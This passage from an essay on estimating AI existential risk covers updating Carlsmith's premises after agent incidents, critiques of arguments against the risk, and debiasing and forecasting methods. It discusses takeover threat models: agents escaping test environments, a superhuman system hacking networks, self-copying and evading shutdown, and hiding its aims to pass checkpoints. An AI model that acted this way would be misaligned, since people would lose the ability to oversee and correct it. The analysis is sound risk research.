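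The fourth and fifth premises are harder to update. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and the companies stopped the agents and paused some of their work. Carlsmith expected such warnings, and he gave the fourth premise only 65% partly because people might respond to them well. So a good response should lower that probability, and a poor one should raise it. None of this affects the sixth premise, which is mostly about values.

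Suppose a reader thinks the incidents have a likelihood ratio of 2 for the third premise. Her probability for it rises from 40% to 57%, and the total rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. If she also thinks the pauses were a good sign and lowers the fourth premise to 55%, the total falls to 6.2%. She might choose different numbers, but writing them down keeps her from treating one alarming event as evidence for every premise.

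### Arguments that the worry is misplaced

Arguments against AI risk need the same treatment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three of them from interviews, articles and blog posts. Their version of the claim that the worry distracts from present harms has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets AI companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on future AI in their legislation.
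2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. The release of ChatGPT could explain why investment in AI and talk of extinction rose together. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if extinction were drawing attention away from other concerns.

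The second premise depends on attention being limited, so that more attention to one danger means less to another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, and the experiments with news headlines described earlier found no consistent drop in concern about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data might do a lot to reduce discrimination but nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

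Even if the distraction argument is sound, it is not a reason to lower any of Carlsmith's six probabilities. It is about what people should discuss, and a danger can be both real and distracting. A reader who lowers her p(doom) after hearing it has made a mistake, unless she is responding to something else, such as a suspicion that executives exaggerate the danger.

The claim that people will have chances to intervene does bear on p(doom). Swoboda and colleagues set it out roughly like this:

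1. An AI system far more capable than people could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Everyone could accept this conclusion and still have a high p(doom), because people don't always do what they are able to. To lower anyone's estimate, the argument needs another premise, that people will probably notice the danger and agree to act.

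Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after the system exists offer little protection. A system that is much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is strong for a system that already far exceeds human abilities, but it applies much less to the weaker systems that would probably come first. So far, people have managed to stop the agents that have misbehaved.

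*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether leading accounts of how hard it would be to shut down an advanced AI support the fear of catastrophe. It concludes that a clearer view of the problem may weaken traditional arguments for existential risk. It also warns that some technical solutions make systems much less useful. A company under pressure from rivals might then decide not to use those solutions.

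Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before anyone builds such a system more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous design in time and cooperate to prohibit it. They point out that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for in 2023. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give slight grounds for optimism, but they are better evidence that companies will react to failures than that they will agree to stop before one.

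Several checkpoints also seem safer than they are if people treat them as independent. If each of five checkpoints has a 50% chance of failing, multiplying gives about a 3% chance that all five fail. But if there is a 20% chance that a system can hide its aims well enough to get past every checkpoint, the chance that all five fail is at least 20%. People make the same mistake when they multiply the probabilities of the premises in an argument for catastrophe without allowing for how the premises are connected.

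In Carlsmith's terms, the later checkpoints mainly affect the fifth premise. A reader who finds them convincing might halve that premise's probability to 20%, which would lower the total to about 2.6%. The suggestion that people simply shouldn't build such a system conflicts with the second premise, because they would have to resist strong incentives to build it.

The other argument in the paper is that AI is dangerous only because people are reckless, greedy or short-sighted, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover scenarios. This assumes that a good remedy for human failings would make such research unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need the research to find out which failings matter most.

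Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute. That is a reason to ask whether the critics would recognise these versions of their arguments, though it doesn't affect the logic, which anyone can check. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions may not fully capture what individual critics think.

### Checking one's own reaction

Carlsmith reports two doubts about his own judgement that aren't specific to any one premise. Detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody had discussed. And most of the people he talks to about AI are friends and colleagues who are already worried about it, so he mainly hears filtered evidence. He tried to adjust his probabilities for both doubts but found it difficult.

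He also noticed that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Other people can measure their own variation by estimating the six premises on several days without looking at their earlier answers. If someone's overall estimate varies between 3% and 8% when they have learned nothing new, they shouldn't read much into a rise from 5% to 7% after a persuasive talk.

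Another method is to consider the opposite. Before deciding what a test result means, a person asks how she would have judged the test if it had produced the opposite result. For example, someone alarmed that an agent escaped from a test environment can ask whether she would have found the test informative if the agent had stayed inside. She can also list the weakest points of her own position before defending it.

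In the lawsuit experiment described earlier, listing weaknesses cut the gap between the two sides' guesses by nearly four-fifths. General warnings about bias and reminders to be neutral made no detectable difference in similar experiments. So a specific task, such as listing weaknesses, is more likely to help than just resolving to be objective. Nobody seems to have tested this on p(doom), and people who have held a view for years may respond less than students who had taken a side an hour before.

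A slower check is to write down the other side's case, show it to someone who believes it, and revise it until she agrees that it is what she thinks. A sceptic might write that worried people expect AI to hate humanity. A worried reader would correct him, since Carlsmith's argument requires only that people get in the way of what an AI is trying to do. A worried person might write that sceptics think AI will never become very capable, and would learn that many of them expect it to.

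We don't know how this affects people's estimates of AI risk. Participants in the eight-week debate summarised each other's views every two weeks, and the two sides ended up only slightly closer together. But everyone wrote summaries, so there was no comparison group. The method should at least keep people from refuting claims that nobody makes, which is useful even if their estimates don't change.

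People can also write down in advance what would change their minds. This works best with one premise, a definite event and a date. Suppose a woman gives Carlsmith's third premise 40%. She decides to revise that estimate based on whether, within two years, independent evaluators find that models trained not to break out of their test environments still do so in unfamiliar situations. She gives this a 50% chance. If she would go up to 55% if it happens, she must go down to 25% if it doesn't, because the two equally likely estimates must average her current 40%. With Carlsmith's other figures, her total would become either 7.1% or 3.2%.

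She should show the note to someone who disagrees with her, because she could easily decide afterwards that the test was flawed. It is too early to know how well people keep such promises about AI. Participants in the eight-week debate said how various events would change their estimates, but most of the questions about those events resolve in 2030.

Scientists who agree on a test in advance rarely give up their original view when the results come in, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), the survey of 29 scholars described earlier. One scholar said that people "don’t seem to change their minds much. They just open them a little wider." Some did admit to specific errors, and one team found that its own choice of analysis had caused part of the contradiction with its opponents' model. These are the scholars' own accounts,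 so they may make the method look better than it is.

Scored forecasts make it harder for a person to misremember what she expected. She gives probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, then scores each forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

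The forecasting tournament included a question about an AI winning a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' average forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. Both scores are very poor, but one question isn't enough to judge a forecaster. Someone who made 50 forecasts about AI and found that progress usually beat her expectations would have good reason to expect faster progress in future.

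Scores are much less useful for the later premises. A good forecasting record on benchmarks doesn't show that a person can predict whether people will contain a power-seeking system in 2060. Nobody can yet test whether practice with scored forecasts makes a person's p(doom) more accurate, because there is no result to score it against.

People who disagree can also design a test together, and AI may make this easier. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried this in a dispute between two groups of psychologists (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display of photographs. The groups disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community.

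Language models sorted the two sides' claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested initial designs for experiments. The researchers improved the designs and registered two experiments in advance. In the experiments, people did overestimate more when the faces belonged to a local minority, and the two sides' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare this collaboration with one that had no help from AI, so the data alone may explain the convergence.

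Nobody has reported using this method on AI risk, and it would probably be harder there. Two experiments could answer the psychologists' question, but no experiment can show what will happen by 2070. Opponents could still use the method on single premises. For the third premise, one side might predict that training a model not to seek power in tests will carry over to new situations, and the other that it won't. They could agree on the model, the situations and how to measure the result before anyone runs the experiment.

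Both sides of a dispute about faces could reasonably see a language model as impartial, but in a dispute about whether AI is dangerous, the model comes from a company with a stake in the answer. Each side could use a model from a different company to organise the arguments. The two sides could then compare the results and make the final decisions about the design themselves.
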